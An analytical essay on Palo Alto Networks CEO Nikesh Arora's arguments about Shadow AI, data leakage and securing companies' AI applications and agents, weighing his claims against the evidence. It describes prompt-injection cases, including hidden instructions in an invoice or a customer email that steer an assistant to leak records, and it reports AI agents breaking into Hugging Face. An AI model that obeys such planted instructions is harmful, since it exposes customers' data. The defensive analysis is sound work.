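# Nikesh Arora on Shadow AI and the Security of Companies' AI Systems

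## Who Nikesh Arora is and what he argues

Nikesh Arora is the chairman and chief executive of Palo Alto Networks, a computer security company based in Santa Clara, California. He took the job in June 2018. According to the biography in the Detroit Economic Club's *Nikesh Arora*, he previously spent ten years at Google, where he became chief business officer, and then served as president and chief operating officer of SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor. Murray (2018), in *Nikesh Arora to Become CEO of Palo Alto Networks*, called his time at SoftBank "brief and tumultuous".

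The company he joined was known for firewalls, which inspect the traffic entering and leaving a network and block whatever breaks a set of rules. The Israeli entrepreneur Nir Zuk co-founded it in 2005, according to Garfinkle's *Palo Alto Networks' Nikesh Arora is building a defense* (2026). Under Arora it has expanded into protecting cloud services, laptops and web browsers, security monitoring, and managing logins and permissions, partly by buying other firms. In the fiscal year that ended in July 2026 it took in $11.5 billion, only about a tenth of it from hardware, according to Palo Alto Networks' *Q4 2026 Earnings Call* (2026).

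Since chatbots spread through offices, Arora has argued that companies adopt AI faster than they secure it. He has made this argument about AI apps that employees use on their own initiative, AI applications that companies run themselves, and AI agents, which are systems that take actions, such as running code or using other software, with little or no human direction at each step. His company sells AI Access Security for employees' use of AI apps, and AI Runtime Security, followed by Prisma AIRS, for AI applications and agents. It also plans to buy Applied Compute, a startup that trains AI models, to build AI that supervises other AI.

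### Four terms

Shadow AI is employees' use of AI tools for work without their employer's knowledge or approval. For example, an accountant might paste draft results into a personal chatbot account because the approved tool is slow. Data leakage happens when confidential information leaves the company's control through a prompt, an uploaded file or a model's answer. The accountant may have leaked data this way, but an approved assistant can also leak it by showing one client's contract to another client.

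Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its owner or user. For example, a supplier's invoice might contain an instruction in white type for the AI that reads invoices to email the payment records to an outside address. Model misuse, a broader term, means getting a company's AI application to do something its owner did not intend or allow, as when a customer talks a support chatbot into a refund that company policy forbids.

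Arora described most of these early in 2025 in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Palo Alto Networks's Nikesh Arora*. He said employers feared that staff were putting proprietary data into models that would then train on it. Companies building their own applications feared that a model would give wrong answers or that somebody would hijack it. He also mentioned chatbots that gave away cars and refunded airline tickets, and attributed both to hallucination, a model's tendency to produce false statements. But a bot that invents a refund policy has made an error, while a customer who talks a bot into giving away a car has misused it. The difference matters because a filter looking for attacks would catch only the misuse.

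### The argument

Arora's argument starts with the speed of AI adoption. In Palo Alto Networks' *Q4 2024 Earnings Call* (2024), held in August, he told investors that adoption was moving "faster than, honestly, I have seen any other new technology" and that security "might be an afterthought". He called this the typical pattern for an innovation. He gave no measurements for either claim, so both are impressions, though he is well placed to form them.

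Arora argues that AI is harder to secure than earlier software because its output is less predictable. He made this argument at "Hello Tomorrow", a company event on 29 April 2025. According to the transcript, *Palo Alto Networks at Hello Tomorrow* (2025), he said that the makers of ordinary business software know what they have programmed and what output to expect, while an AI system may give one answer today and another in two weeks. Its owner therefore has to inspect what goes into it and what comes out, and keep testing it so that it does not "go rogue".

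An expense form accepts an amount and a date, so its programmers can work through most of what might go wrong before anyone uses it. A chatbot accepts any sentence in any language, so nobody can list its possible inputs beforehand. A test it passes in March is therefore only weak evidence that it will work safely in June, and some of the checking has to happen during use instead of before release. Inspecting an AI system's inputs and outputs while it is in use is called runtime security.

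Arora's case for inspection holds, but his own explanation was a little off. He said that AI would be "constantly learning", but most models in commercial use do not change between conversations. Their answers vary because the software picks words partly by chance, because small changes in wording affect the result, and because vendors replace one version with another. He has since put it better. *$375 billion CEO vouches for AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that at a conference in December 2026 he pointed to chatbots that answer the same question differently when someone rephrases it slightly.

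However, security products that rely on AI also inherit some of the unpredictability they are meant to contain. In June 2026, on Palo Alto Networks' *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), Arora said that the most advanced general models, when used for defense, often raised false alarms at rates of up to 25 percent, and that one wrong decision to block something could take down a global production network. He was arguing that such models need his company's data in order to be reliable.

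Arora said at *Palo Alto Networks at Hello Tomorrow* that an agent needs authority to act, but that nobody should grant it before they trust the agent. He compared this to driverless cars, which first warned drivers of obstacles and then took over on easy stretches of road. Passengers in San Francisco began riding in Waymo's driverless taxis only after long investment. He said there is "no shortcut" to this. He was speaking mainly of his own company's security agents, which were to begin by recommending fixes and take over a task once customers had watched them do it correctly many times.

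This advice is sensible, but the comparison makes agents seem easier to assess than they are. A driverless taxi does one job, on public roads, and its maker can count miles and crashes. An office agent may handle invoices and then rewrite code, so a good record at one task is weak evidence of how it will do at the next. Arora had also complicated the analogy himself in the Sequoia Capital interview, where he said that Waymo would not exist if its makers had asked a security person first.

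Companies have not waited, either. By September 2026 Arora was telling investors that a single employee could now direct thousands of agents, and that many agents operated outside formal governance, often without properly limited permissions. On the same Palo Alto Networks call he said that customers want a robust "security harness" around AI before they deploy it. Some companies or departments may be deploying agents without these controls while others wait for them, but he did not say how common either was. In December 2026 he himself was still wary of "letting agents have agency just yet", and gave mortgage and insurance decisions as examples, because a regulator can demand an explanation of each one.

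Arora nevertheless told Sequoia Capital that it would be irresponsible for companies not to experiment with AI. He said they could do so safely by running the model in a closed environment, giving it no control over anything, and comparing its answers with those of their best people. His own managers, he said, collected 70 ideas for using AI and cut them to seven before they started. He describes security leaders as risk managers whose job is to find out what the business needs and deliver it with as little risk as possible.

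In February 2026 Arora summed up this argument in Palo Alto Networks' *PANW Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), calling security the "enabling layer" that lets innovation go ahead safely. He said the main question for companies was shifting from what AI can do to how to control it. Investors at the time feared that AI would take business from security companies, and Channel Dive (2026) quotes Arora on the same call as "still confused" about why the market saw a threat. By saying that AI adoption depends on security, he was also telling shareholders that the company would grow with it.

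Two days later, at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, he extended his criticism from companies to governments. In remarks carried by New Kerala's *AI Outpaces Governance, Threatens Security* (2026), he said AI was accelerating faster than "our institutions and governance framework" and that the gap could become a tangible threat. He named governance and accountability, the effect on jobs, and security as the problems to solve. He also told people worried about their jobs that AI would take longer to replace them than they think, because people will be slow to trust agents.

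Arora described the rules he would like more clearly in the Sequoia interview a year earlier. He thinks AI that controls critical systems, such as an electrical grid or shipping routes, should go through government certification, much as a new drug does. Everywhere else, he thinks a company that deploys AI badly should be responsible for the result, as a carmaker is for a bad car. The second rule would cover most offices, and it would make Palo Alto Networks' customers responsible for securing AI.

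### Platformization

Arora also wants customers to buy many security products from one supplier instead of assembling them from several, an approach he calls "platformization" and brings up on nearly every earnings call. CRN's *Palo Alto Networks Q4 2025 Earnings* (2025) describes it as selling customers more of the company's portfolio to give them a consistent security experience.

The technical argument is about speed. An intruder may enter through a laptop, steal a password and then copy files from a cloud account. If products from three suppliers each record one of those steps, someone has to connect the records, whereas software that holds them all can do so at once. In June 2026 Arora said that most customers of XSIAM, the company's product for security monitoring centers, responded to threats in under ten minutes, where they had once needed days or weeks. This before-and-after comparison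 comes from the seller and does not show how the same customers would have fared with a modern product from another supplier.

The commercial case for platforms is that they bring in more revenue per customer. Annual recurring revenue (ARR) is the yearly value of a company's current subscription contracts. According to Constellation Research's *Palo Alto Networks Q3 solid, says customers into platform play* (2024), Arora said in May 2024 that a new customer typically brought between $200,000 and $800,000 of ARR from the newer products, and a fully "platformed" one between $2 million and $14 million. The low end of the second range is ten times that of the first. The company counted well over 1,000 such arrangements among its 5,000 largest customers in August 2024, and about 2,280 platform customers in June 2026, including those of firms it had bought. It hopes to pass 4,000 by fiscal 2030.

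Chirag Mehta, an analyst at Constellation Research, argued against relying on a single platform in the same article. He thinks it limits customers' choices and that defenders do better with varied signals from many systems. The more a customer depends on one platform, the harder it is to leave, and the supplier can then raise prices. Arora unintentionally conceded part of this when he was asked about acquisitions in September 2026. He said that his company watches 40 or 50 funded startups in a category, sometimes finds that one of them had the right strategy when his own engineers did not, and then buys that startup. A customer might reasonably want to buy the startup's product before the acquisition.

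Arora combines his argument about AI with a separate one for platformization, or buying all security from one supplier. In August 2024 he remarked on security as an afterthought, added one sentence about attackers' use of AI, and concluded that customers need platformization. By September 2026 he was calling it "the only viable strategy". But if AI systems need inspection at the moment of use, a company can buy that inspection from a specialist and keep its other suppliers. The unpredictability of AI does not settle whether one supplier for everything would do the job better.

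### What his word is worth as evidence

Most of these statements come from earnings calls, product launches, conference stages and friendly interviews. A partner at Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm, has been involved with Palo Alto Networks since the company's formation. The company is accountable under securities law for the revenue and customer figures Arora gives investors, but his claims that security is an afterthought, or that a strategy is the only viable one, are unaudited opinions.

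There are still good reasons to listen to Arora. His company had about 70,000 customers in early 2025. By June 2026 it had more than 125 million sensors, which are devices and programs that watch activity on customers' networks, laptops and cloud systems. They sent back over 17 petabytes of data a day. That spring Anthropic's model Mythos, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, alarmed many executives, and Arora's company held 800 meetings with customers in six weeks. So when he reports what companies worry about, he has probably heard those worries many times. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has often asked Arora for advice, according to Garfinkle.

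Arora does not always play up the danger. In December 2026 he told his audience that people "shouldn't be scared at all" of AI-powered hacking and that he thought the defenders were winning. His reassurance deserves some weight, but less than it would from someone with nothing to sell, because each new AI system a reassured customer deploys is another that needs protection.

One reason to discount Arora's argument is how much his company, Palo Alto Networks, stands to gain from it. Alspach's *5 Takeaways On Palo Alto Networks' $4.5B Acquisition Deal, AI Growth* (2026) reports that Prisma AIRS had more than 1,000 customers and nearly $170 million in ARR by November 2026, five quarters after its launch. Arora said then that training and securing companies' AI could become bigger than everything the company does today. MarketWatch's *Palo Alto Networks' stock soars* (2026) reported that the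 company's share price had nearly doubled over the year and that investors were treating it as a beneficiary of AI. Arora is open about this interest. He joked that the heads of the AI labs had shown AI to be so dangerous that "business is great for us", and he told analysts in September that the major breaches he expects in coming years would generally be a "tailwind" for the industry.

Arora may be right despite having such a large interest, but his evidence is limited. Executives who agree to meet a security supplier are more likely than others to be worried already. His company says it blocks 30 billion attacks a day, but it decides what counts as an attack, and outsiders cannot examine the data or learn how many of those attempts would have done harm.

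On the February 2026 Palo Alto Networks call, Arora cited research in which Unit 42, the company's investigations team, concluded that 90 percent of the breaches it studied were preventable and came from basic gaps in visibility and controls. He took this as support for buying a platform, but a security manager could just as well take it as a reason to close those gaps first with products their company already owns.

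## Employees using AI apps their company has not approved

In May 2024, on Palo Alto Networks' *Q3 2024 Earnings Call* (2024), Arora told investors that almost 50 percent of the employees at most companies were already using some AI application. Companies were still experimenting with AI, he said, but "as usual, their employees are way ahead". He called this great for the adoption of AI, and also the start of "a whole new set of threats". He gave no source for the figure, which covered every kind of AI application, including the copilots that employers buy for their staff, so only part of it can be Shadow AI.

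Two years later, in 2026, Arora told the podcast 20VC that 90 percent of enterprise employees "are not AI savvy" and blamed a shortage of training, according to AI Magazine's *Palo Alto CEO Takes on AI*. The two figures are compatible, since somebody can use a chatbot every day and get little out of it, but both are unsupported. Arora expects to transform 20 to 25 percent of his own workforce of about 21,000 within a year, partly by recruiting at hackathons and replacing people who leave. He clearly wants employees to use more AI, as long as their employer can supervise it.

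He is stricter about AI browsers, which can carry out tasks for the user, such as booking a trip. He predicted on CNBC on 4 September 2025 that companies would not allow such browsers "in 24 months" (September 2027) unless the makers built in controls for credentials and enterprise security, according to PYMNTS's *Palo Alto Networks CEO Says Enterprises Cautious About Agentic AI*.

The worry is reasonable because an AI browser can use accounts the employee is already logged into, so a prompt injection hidden in a web page could direct it to the employee's email or the company's sales records. With an ordinary browser, the attacker would still have to fool the employee. But Arora was also describing a market for his own company, which sells a browser with security controls and was then buying CyberArk, which protects credentials, for $25 billion. At the 2026 RSA security conference, Arora's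 company announced data protection rules that work inside the browser when employees use AI, according to Info-Tech Research Group.

### How AI Access Security works

Palo Alto Networks (2024) announced AI Access Security, its product for employees' use of AI apps, on 7 May 2024. Arora expected it to go on sale in early July, but a company release carried in KBI.Media's *Palo Alto Networks Rolls out Secure AI by Design Portfolio* gave the date as 15 August. On 19 August he told investors that over 1,000 customers were interested in deploying it. Those customers had not necessarily bought it, but the product was easy to sell because more than 5,000 customers already used Prisma Access, the company's cloud service for inspecting the traffic of remote workers and branch offices, and could switch it on as an extra subscription. Arora had said in May that such customers were content to wait for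 it instead of buying from another company.

The product first has to recognise that an employee is using an AI app. According to Palo Alto Networks' *AI Access Security FAQs*, the firewall or Prisma Access compares traffic with each app's known traits, decodes the protocol, and uses rules of thumb when those methods are not enough. Most web traffic is encrypted, so the customer must also let the firewall decrypt it before the product can read the prompts. Palo Alto Networks' *Strata Cloud Manager* includes this step in its instructions for ChatGPT. The FAQ, written for the launch, listed more than 600 AI apps in the product's catalogue. By June 2025, Palo Alto Networks' datasheet *AI Access Security* (2025) gave the number as "thousands".

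Each app in the catalogue gets a risk score from 1 (low) to 5 (high). The company's staff look up or test an app's attributes, such as how people log in and whether the maker trains its models on what users submit. They score each attribute, give it a weight between 0 and 100, and take the weighted average, so an attribute with a weight of 80 counts four times as much as one with a weight of 20. Attributes specific to AI count extra, according to Palo Alto Networks' *View the Risk Scores Assigned to GenAI Apps*. The score doesn't account for what a particular employee does with the app. Pasting a merger plan into an app that scores 2 may do more harm than translating a lunch menu in one that scores 5.

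The customer then decides which apps to allow. Administrators can tag an app as Sanctioned or Tolerated. According to Palo Alto Networks' *Perform Initial AI Access Security Configuration*, every app without either tag counts as Unsanctioned. Starter rules let employees reach the sanctioned apps and block many risky ones. The customer can also write narrower rules, for example to open an app only to the legal department, or to allow a chatbot through the company's paid account but block the free version. This last option matters because a chatbot may handle data differently depending on the account.

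These rules are deterministic controls, meaning they always give the same decision on the same input, but they can still surprise the people who write them. Palo Alto Networks' *Create Custom Policy Rules to Control GenAI App Usage (Strata Cloud Manager)* gives an example in which one rule lets a group of users into an app and scans what they send, while another blocks the same group from the same app. The users get in because the software checks the first kind of rule before the second and stops at the first match.

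When a rule allows an app, the product can scan prompts and uploaded files for confidential data. It looks for patterns that the customer defines or picks from a list, and uses machine learning to recognise data with no fixed format, such as source code. Palo Alto Networks' *Introducing AI Access Security* reports over 300 of these classifiers. This scanning is less predictable than the access rules because a sentence that reveals a trade secret has no distinctive format, unlike a card number, which has a standard length and a check digit.

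According to the company's overview, the product does not scan or log chatbots' answers, but according to its FAQ, the product inspects them for malicious links and files. Both may be accurate if the overview is referring to confidential data and the FAQ to malware. In that case, the product would do little about confidential data that leaks through a chatbot's answers.

### A customer list in a chatbot

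Suppose a saleswoman at an insurance company wants to sort 400 customers by region and plans to paste their names, addresses and policy numbers into a free chatbot that nobody has approved. Her work laptop's traffic goes through the company's firewall. If the app is in the catalogue and the starter rules cover it, the firewall blocks the site before she can paste anything.

If her employer tolerates the app, the page opens and the scanner checks her prompt as she sends it. The addresses and policy numbers match a rule for customer data, so the product blocks the prompt and records an incident. Palo Alto Networks' Prisma Browser can act earlier because it detects the pasting itself. According to the company's *Discover Risks Posed by GenAI Apps on Prisma Browser*, the browser can warn her, ask for a business reason or send the request to an administrator, and it also covers typing, printing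 and screen sharing.

How much of this works depends on the app. At launch, the product could scan data going to only about 30 of the apps it recognised. Palo Alto Networks' *GenAI Apps Supported by Enterprise Data Loss Prevention (E-DLP)* now lists several hundred, but for most of them the product can scan only typed text or only uploaded files. For example, it can scan a PDF that an employee uploads to AskYourPDF, but not the questions they type there. Even for Microsoft Copilot and Perplexity, scanning typed text requires a recent version of the firewall's software.

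If she photographs her screen with her own phone and sends the picture to the chatbot over a mobile network, the traffic never passes through the firewall, Prisma Access or the company's browser, so AI Access Security can't inspect it. Nor can it inspect the list if she takes it home on paper. Her employer could make both harder by limiting who can open the full list, which would also help protect it against other kinds of leak.

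### How common the practice is

*The State of Generative AI in 2025* (2025), Palo Alto Networks' largest body of evidence, analyzes traffic logs from 7,051 customers worldwide for all of 2024. It covers third-party AI apps that employees reached through the company's firewalls or Prisma Access. Traffic to these apps grew by more than 890 percent during the year. The average organization used 66 of them, and the company rated 6.6 of those, or 10 percent, as high-risk.

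The study records what employees did instead of what they remember or admit, so it is good evidence that they use many AI apps. It is much weaker evidence about Shadow AI, because its counts do not separate approved apps from unapproved ones. Grammarly, a writing assistant, accounted for almost 40 percent of the transactions among the ten most used apps, and ChatGPT for about 8 percent. Microsoft 365 Copilot and Microsoft Power Apps, which many employers buy for their staff, together made up another 26 percent. Transactions are also a poor measure of how many people use an app, because a tool that checks text as somebody types may generate far more of them than a chatbot does.

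One finding does suggest that employees use AI apps before their employers approve them. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, traffic to DeepSeek rose by 1,800 percent in two months. Few large companies approve a new supplier that quickly, so much of this use was probably unapproved. However, the rise started from a low base, and some of it may have come from security and engineering teams testing the model with permission.

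The sample includes only companies that had already bought the seller's security products, and these may be more careful or larger than other companies. A survey of workers avoids that problem. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), a study by University of Melbourne researchers and the accounting and consulting firm KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. About 58 percent of the employees said they intentionally used AI at work regularly. Almost half admitted to using it in ways that broke company policy, including putting sensitive company information into free public tools, and 57 percent said they had hidden their use of AI or presented its output as their own work.

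These answers make Arora's "almost 50 percent" believable, although the researchers collected them more than half a year after he spoke. They also come closer to measuring Shadow AI than the traffic study does. But workers can break a policy without using an unapproved app, and those who pass off a chatbot's draft as their own may have used a tool their employer provided. People may also underreport conduct that could get them into trouble, even in an anonymous survey. It is safe to conclude that Shadow AI is common, but no single percentage for it is very reliable.

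### How much harm it has done

The traffic study also counted data-loss incidents in anonymized records from January to March 2025. The average monthly number involving generative AI had risen 2.5 times, and these made up 14 percent of all data-loss incidents in the customers' traffic to online software. In *GenAI's Impact*, the company's summary of the study, Oswal (2025) presented these figures as a sign that businesses face an increased risk of exposing sensitive data.

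An incident here means that something an employee sent matched a rule about confidential data. The software may have blocked the message, and the match may have been a false alarm. The number of incidents can also rise without employees becoming more careless, because more people use AI, more customers switch on the scanner, or the scanner covers more apps. The company was certainly adding apps, since it planned to double the number it could scan within months of the launch. The increase therefore shows that employees often try to send data their employers want to keep, but not how many customers were harmed or secrets lost.

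In *How to tackle the rising threat of shadow AI*, Cogswell (2025), an executive at the company's Unit 42, attributed about 40 percent of cloud security incidents in 2024 to unmonitored cloud systems and other unapproved technology. She was more cautious about unmonitored AI platforms, writing only that they have "the potential" to lead to similar incidents. The analogy is fair, but the 40 percent figure does not measure incidents caused by Shadow AI.

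IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2025) comes closer to measuring harm. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, studied 600 organizations breached between March 2024 and February 2025. One in five reported a breach due to Shadow AI. Breaches at organizations with a lot of Shadow AI cost an average of $670,000 more than breaches at those with little or none. The average cost of all breaches in the study was $4.44 million.

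The study is evidence of harm, but it does not show that one company in five loses data through Shadow AI, because every organization in the sample had suffered a breach. The extra $670,000 is a difference between two groups of companies. A company that lets unapproved AI spread may also be lax about passwords and backups, which could account for some of the extra cost. IBM also sells security products and advice, so its incentives resemble Arora's.

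Some of the harm would be hard for any study to find. The saleswoman's list may sit unread for years on a server belonging to the chatbot's maker. It may also become training data, or leak if somebody breaks into the maker's systems, and her employer might never trace the leak back to her. Sending the list could break a confidentiality agreement even if no outsider looked at it. So the shortage of documented damage is a reason to doubt the more alarming claims, but it does not show that the practice is safe.

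### Watching staff and blocking apps

The product has an optional feature, described in Palo Alto Networks' *GenAI Prompt Logging*, that stores what employees write to ChatGPT, Claude, Google Gemini and Perplexity, along with who wrote it and when. Ordinary administrators see a cleaned-up version of up to 2,000 characters. Senior administrators can open the original after dismissing a warning, and exported files contain the full text. Employees ask chatbots about illnesses, quarrels with their manager and how to word a resignation letter, so the stored prompts could easily include things an employer should not read.

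A company is entitled to protect its data on its own equipment, but it can scan prompts for customer records without keeping readable copies of the rest. It could scan everything, store only the prompts that match a rule, and tell its staff that it does so. The product also creates no audit record when somebody switches logging on or off, so employees depend on their employer to limit and disclose its use. They also depend on the people allowed to read the original prompts not to misuse that access.

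An employee who finds a chatbot blocked on her laptop can turn to her phone, where her employer can neither scan the prompt nor learn that she sent it. The dashboard would then show a successful block even though the data leaked. Companies also block respectable tools. In the traffic study, customers blocked 30 percent of attempts to use Amazon Bedrock, a service through which developers reach AI models. The most blocked app, a free collection of file tools called TinyWow, was not far above that at 37 percent. Some of the customers blocking Bedrock may have had good reasons, such as an approved alternative, but a block by itself doesn't give developers a tool they can use.

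Offering employees an approved tool that does the job is the better answer. This fits Arora's position, since he wants staff to use AI more, and the product lets a customer steer them towards a company account. A warning or a request for a reason is often better than a flat refusal, because the employee can still finish the work and the employer learns which tools people need. This will not stop somebody who is stealing data, and an approved tool still needs limits on what employees put into it. But most Shadow AI probably comes from people trying to get their work done, like the accountant whose approved tool was too slow.

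Companies should set clear rules first, which costs far less than buying a subscription. Cogswell recommends starting with rules of engagement for every AI tool, and Oswal includes training among the company's recommendations. In the Melbourne survey, only about 40 percent of employees said their workplace had a policy or guidance on generative AI. Many of the others may be using unapproved apps because nobody has told them which ones are approved.

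## Protecting the AI applications a company runs itself

Rules for employees do little to protect an AI application that a company builds itself, such as a support chatbot or an assistant that answers email. Strangers can send text to the model through the application, which also needs access to company data, such as orders or account balances, to be useful. Customers treat its answers as statements from the company, so the company has to deal with any false promises they contain.

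The danger comes mainly from AI applications that both read strangers' messages and have access to private data, because they can send that data to a stranger. A chatbot that reads strangers' messages but can't reach private data has little to leak, and an assistant that summarizes payroll figures for the finance department reads nothing a stranger wrote. Ordinary software safeguards don't fully prevent such leaks, because a language model receives its owner's instructions and the stranger's message as one stretch of text and can't reliably distinguish the two.

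Arora discussed the problem in the Sequoia Capital interview early in 2025, shortly after DeepSeek released its R1 model. His interviewer, Pat Grady, mentioned a report in which all 50 prompt injections tried against R1 had worked. Arora accepted that R1 might have weaker guardrails (the limits that developers put on a model's behavior) than more expensive models. But he said the expensive ones had "loopholes" too, and that a company giving any model control over something would have to add better guardrails of its own. He wanted to put a "straitjacket" around the model so that it would respond only to its task. For example, he said a model for improving a manufacturing process shouldn't discuss rewriting Shakespeare.

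This is good advice, since a narrow task makes misuse easier to spot and separate guardrails let a company change models without rebuilding them. But limiting an application to one subject does less against prompt injection, because an attacker can stay on that subject. For example, support assistants routinely handle requests for a customer's address, so an attacker's request for one can look normal.

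Arora also said that the people who make a model are responsible for its behavior, while his company's job is to stop others from hijacking or manipulating it. That leaves his customers to deal with wrong answers the model gives when no one has manipulated it.

### From AI Runtime Security to Prisma AIRS

The company's first product for these applications was AI Runtime Security, which Arora called "the AI firewall". *Secure AI Applications by Design. AI Runtime Security, Now Available* (Patel, 2024) announced its release for applications on the cloud services of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The product maps a customer's AI applications, models, datasets and plug-ins, and inspects the traffic among them and with the outside world. According to Patel, it blocks prompt injections and malicious links, and looks for more than 1,000 patterns of sensitive data to keep models from revealing such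 data in their answers. That year the company also introduced a separate tool for AI posture management, which means checking the settings and permissions of AI systems.

In April 2025 it launched Prisma AIRS, which combined these functions and several others in one product. It also announced that it would buy Protect AI, a startup that secured AI models and applications. At *Hello Tomorrow* the next day, Anand Oswal, the executive presenting the product, argued that customers had been buying a different tool for each function, and that these tools did not share information about threats. This argument, which the company makes about nearly everything it sells, has some merit here because a weakness found by one tool can be used to write a rule that another enforces.

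Palo Alto Networks completed the purchase by the end of July 2025, as Arora reported in the *Q4 2025 Earnings Call* (2025). By November it had built Protect AI's technology into Prisma AIRS 2.0, according to the *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025). Arora said on that call that 78 percent of organizations were embracing AI and that "a staggering 94%" lacked the necessary guardrails. He didn't say who produced the figures or what counted as a guardrail, so the 94 percent figure is of little use.

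### What the product checks

Many companies start with a model that someone else has published. Some model files can carry hidden code that runs when software unpacks them, so Prisma AIRS scans the files before the customer uses the model. In the demonstration at *Palo Alto Networks at Hello Tomorrow*, it scanned two models, found a flaw of this kind in one and blocked it. Oswal said that the company already analyzed 80 to 100 million files a day for malware and was extending that system to models. That experience should help with malicious code, but it will help less if somebody has trained the model to misbehave, because the fault is then spread across the model's numerical parameters.

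The configuration check looks for risky settings and excessive permissions. In the same demonstration, it found that an assistant for handling sales leads could change and delete records in Salesforce, a customer database, and the presenter removed those permissions with one click. This is probably the most valuable function, because an assistant without permission to delete records can't delete them, even if an attacker persuades it to try. A careful administrator can do the same work without Prisma AIRS, but a tool helps when a company has hundreds of applications and has lost track of the permissions it granted.

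AI red teaming means attacking one's own AI system to find its weaknesses. Prisma AIRS does this with several AI agents that try an attack, study the response and adapt. A full run can take hours. It produces a list of vulnerabilities, recommended rules for runtime security, and advice on which form of Palo Alto Networks' own protection to install. This is convenient, but it means the company that tests the application also sells the fix. A customer could reasonably ask someone else to check the most serious findings and any clean results, since a clean result shows only that these particular attacks failed.

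To protect an application while it runs, customers can route its traffic through a software firewall in their cloud, or have the application send prompts and answers to the company's service to be checked. In April 2025 Oswal said the product covered more than 27 prompt injection techniques. It also looks for confidential data, malicious code in the model's output and floods of requests meant to overload the model.

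This inspection makes the application more expensive to run. On the Palo Alto Networks (2026) earnings call of 18 November, Arora estimated that Prisma AIRS would cost customers 2 to 5 percent of what they spend on tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. A company with a $1 million token bill would pay $20,000 to $50,000. He argued that if the world buys $1 trillion of tokens, security spending must "by definition" come to 3 to 5 percent of that. This is a forecast, and cheaper inspection or a few good permission rules could make it wrong.

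### An email with hidden instructions

Suppose an online furniture shop uses an AI assistant to answer email. Someone writes to ask about a lamp that hasn't arrived on time. The email also contains instructions, invisible to a human reader, for the assistant to look up another customer's order and include that person's home address in its reply.

Scanning the model file would not have helped, because the model is clean and the attack arrives months later in an ordinary email. The configuration check might have shown that the assistant can open every customer's orders. If the shop had then restricted each conversation to the sender's own verified account, the attack would have failed even if the model followed the email's instructions. AI red teaming might have shown before launch that the assistant follows instructions buried in emails, giving the shop time to change the design.

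When the email arrives, runtime security scans all of it, including the hidden text, for signs of an attack. If it finds any, it blocks the email from reaching the model. Otherwise, the assistant looks up the address and writes it into a reply.

The product can still inspect that reply, but a furniture shop's emails are full of addresses, and pattern matching can't determine whether an address belongs to the recipient. It would work much better on a stolen card number, because the shop has no reason to email one to anybody.

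The filter can also block legitimate emails. A customer might write, "Please ignore my last message and send the sofa to my new address." That looks a bit like an attempt to override the assistant's instructions. If the filter blocks the email and nobody follows up, the sofa goes to the old address.

Even a small error rate matters when most emails are honest. The shop might receive 10,000 emails a day, ten of them attacks. A filter that catches nine of the attacks and wrongly flags 1 percent of the honest emails would block about 100 emails from honest customers, and more than nine in ten of its alarms would be false. If it wrongly flagged only 0.1 percent, it would block about ten honest emails, and roughly half of its alarms would be real.

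The shop can reduce the damage by sending flagged emails to an employee instead of rejecting them. Customers expect to wait for a reply to an email, but this approach works badly for an application that has to answer within a second or that helps run a production line.

Arora told Sequoia Capital that security software in the path of live traffic has to meet a higher standard of precision, because a supplier that brings down its customers' systems loses its "license to operate". This fear is healthy, but it also gives suppliers a reason to use lenient filters, which let more attacks through, because customers will notice an outage and blame the supplier, while a missed injection may go unnoticed for months.

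### Whether the filters work

The company has said much more publicly about what its filters look for than about how often they succeed. The 27 techniques and 1,000 data patterns are counts of what the filters look for. A filter could recognize all 27 techniques and still miss most attacks if attackers mainly use others. Patel tells customers they can "rest assured" that the product protects them from a wide range of threats, but he gives no detection rate or false alarm rate and cites no outside test.

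In a convincing test, an independent team would attack several applications with and without the product. The team would need time to study the filter first, as a serious attacker would, and would report how many attacks succeeded and how many legitimate requests the filter blocked. A large customer could run a small version of this test during a trial, using its own application and a month of real messages.

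The 50 successes in 50 attempts that Grady mentioned were against DeepSeek's own guardrails, not a separate filter. That result is a good reason not to rely on a model's built-in limits alone, but it doesn't settle whether a separate filter would work. Arora's reply was more relevant to filters in general. He expected guardrails to block more and more of the simple attempts, but said sophisticated attacks could still work, even on expensive models.

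He returned to the question on the November 2026 call, saying his company had worked out the common techniques for attacking language models, such as prompt injection, and built controls against them, and "that was also okay". He may have meant that building the controls was manageable, since he had just said that finding a customer's AI systems was easy, or that the controls worked tolerably well. Either would be a modest claim by his standards, and he gave no figure for how many attacks the controls stop.

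Arora said that after AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, in the summer of 2026, his company concluded that deterministic controls could not cover everything an agent might do. This is part of his case for supervisory models, which are AI models trained to watch other AI. Later in the call, he described the idea of protecting a customer's AI without being able to see what is happening inside it as "insane".

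This is a large change from early 2025, when he told Sequoia Capital that he would put a firewall around a customer's model and "it doesn't matter what you got". He was now speaking mainly about agents, which can do more unexpected things than a chatbot. He had also just agreed to spend $4.5 billion on a company that trains models. Both facts make the new position more convenient for him, but it is still an admission that counts against a product he sells.

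Arora has also set a higher standard than "okay" for security products. In February 2026 an analyst asked him whether general language models might replace some of them. He answered that the models were no threat to those products until they reached 99 or 99.9 percent accuracy, because attackers need to succeed only once, according to the transcript in MarketBeat's *Palo Alto Networks Q2 2026 Earnings Report* (2026). The same reasoning applies to a filter against prompt injection, since an attacker can send the furniture shop a thousand differently worded emails and needs only one to get through.

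Filters are still worth having because they stop crude attacks cheaply, make attackers work harder, and leave a record that helps the company investigate. But a company should design the application assuming that some injections will get past them. It should limit what the assistant can read, give it only the permissions it needs, and require an employee's approval for anything expensive or irreversible.

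### How fast companies are adopting AI

Demand for all this depends on how many companies run important AI applications, and Arora's statements about that have varied. In August 2025 he repeated his claim that AI was spreading faster than any earlier technology, citing his company's study of traffic to outside AI apps. That study provides little evidence about applications that companies had built themselves.

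Arora sounded more cautious in Palo Alto Networks' *Securing AI Without Slowing Business* (2026), a company podcast from January. He said AI would change people's lives, but "we're not seeing it at scale in our customers just yet." That morning he had spoken to a chief information officer who was busy working out how to deploy AI and whether it would solve real problems. The CIO never said he was worried about security, only that his team was "jerry-rigging" some protection. Arora said people worry about break-ins once they expect a thing to work, and many companies hadn't reached that point. This is his most persuasive account of why security comes late, and it makes the delay look fairly rational.

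The table sets his later remarks beside the figures for Prisma AIRS that he gave on the same earnings calls.

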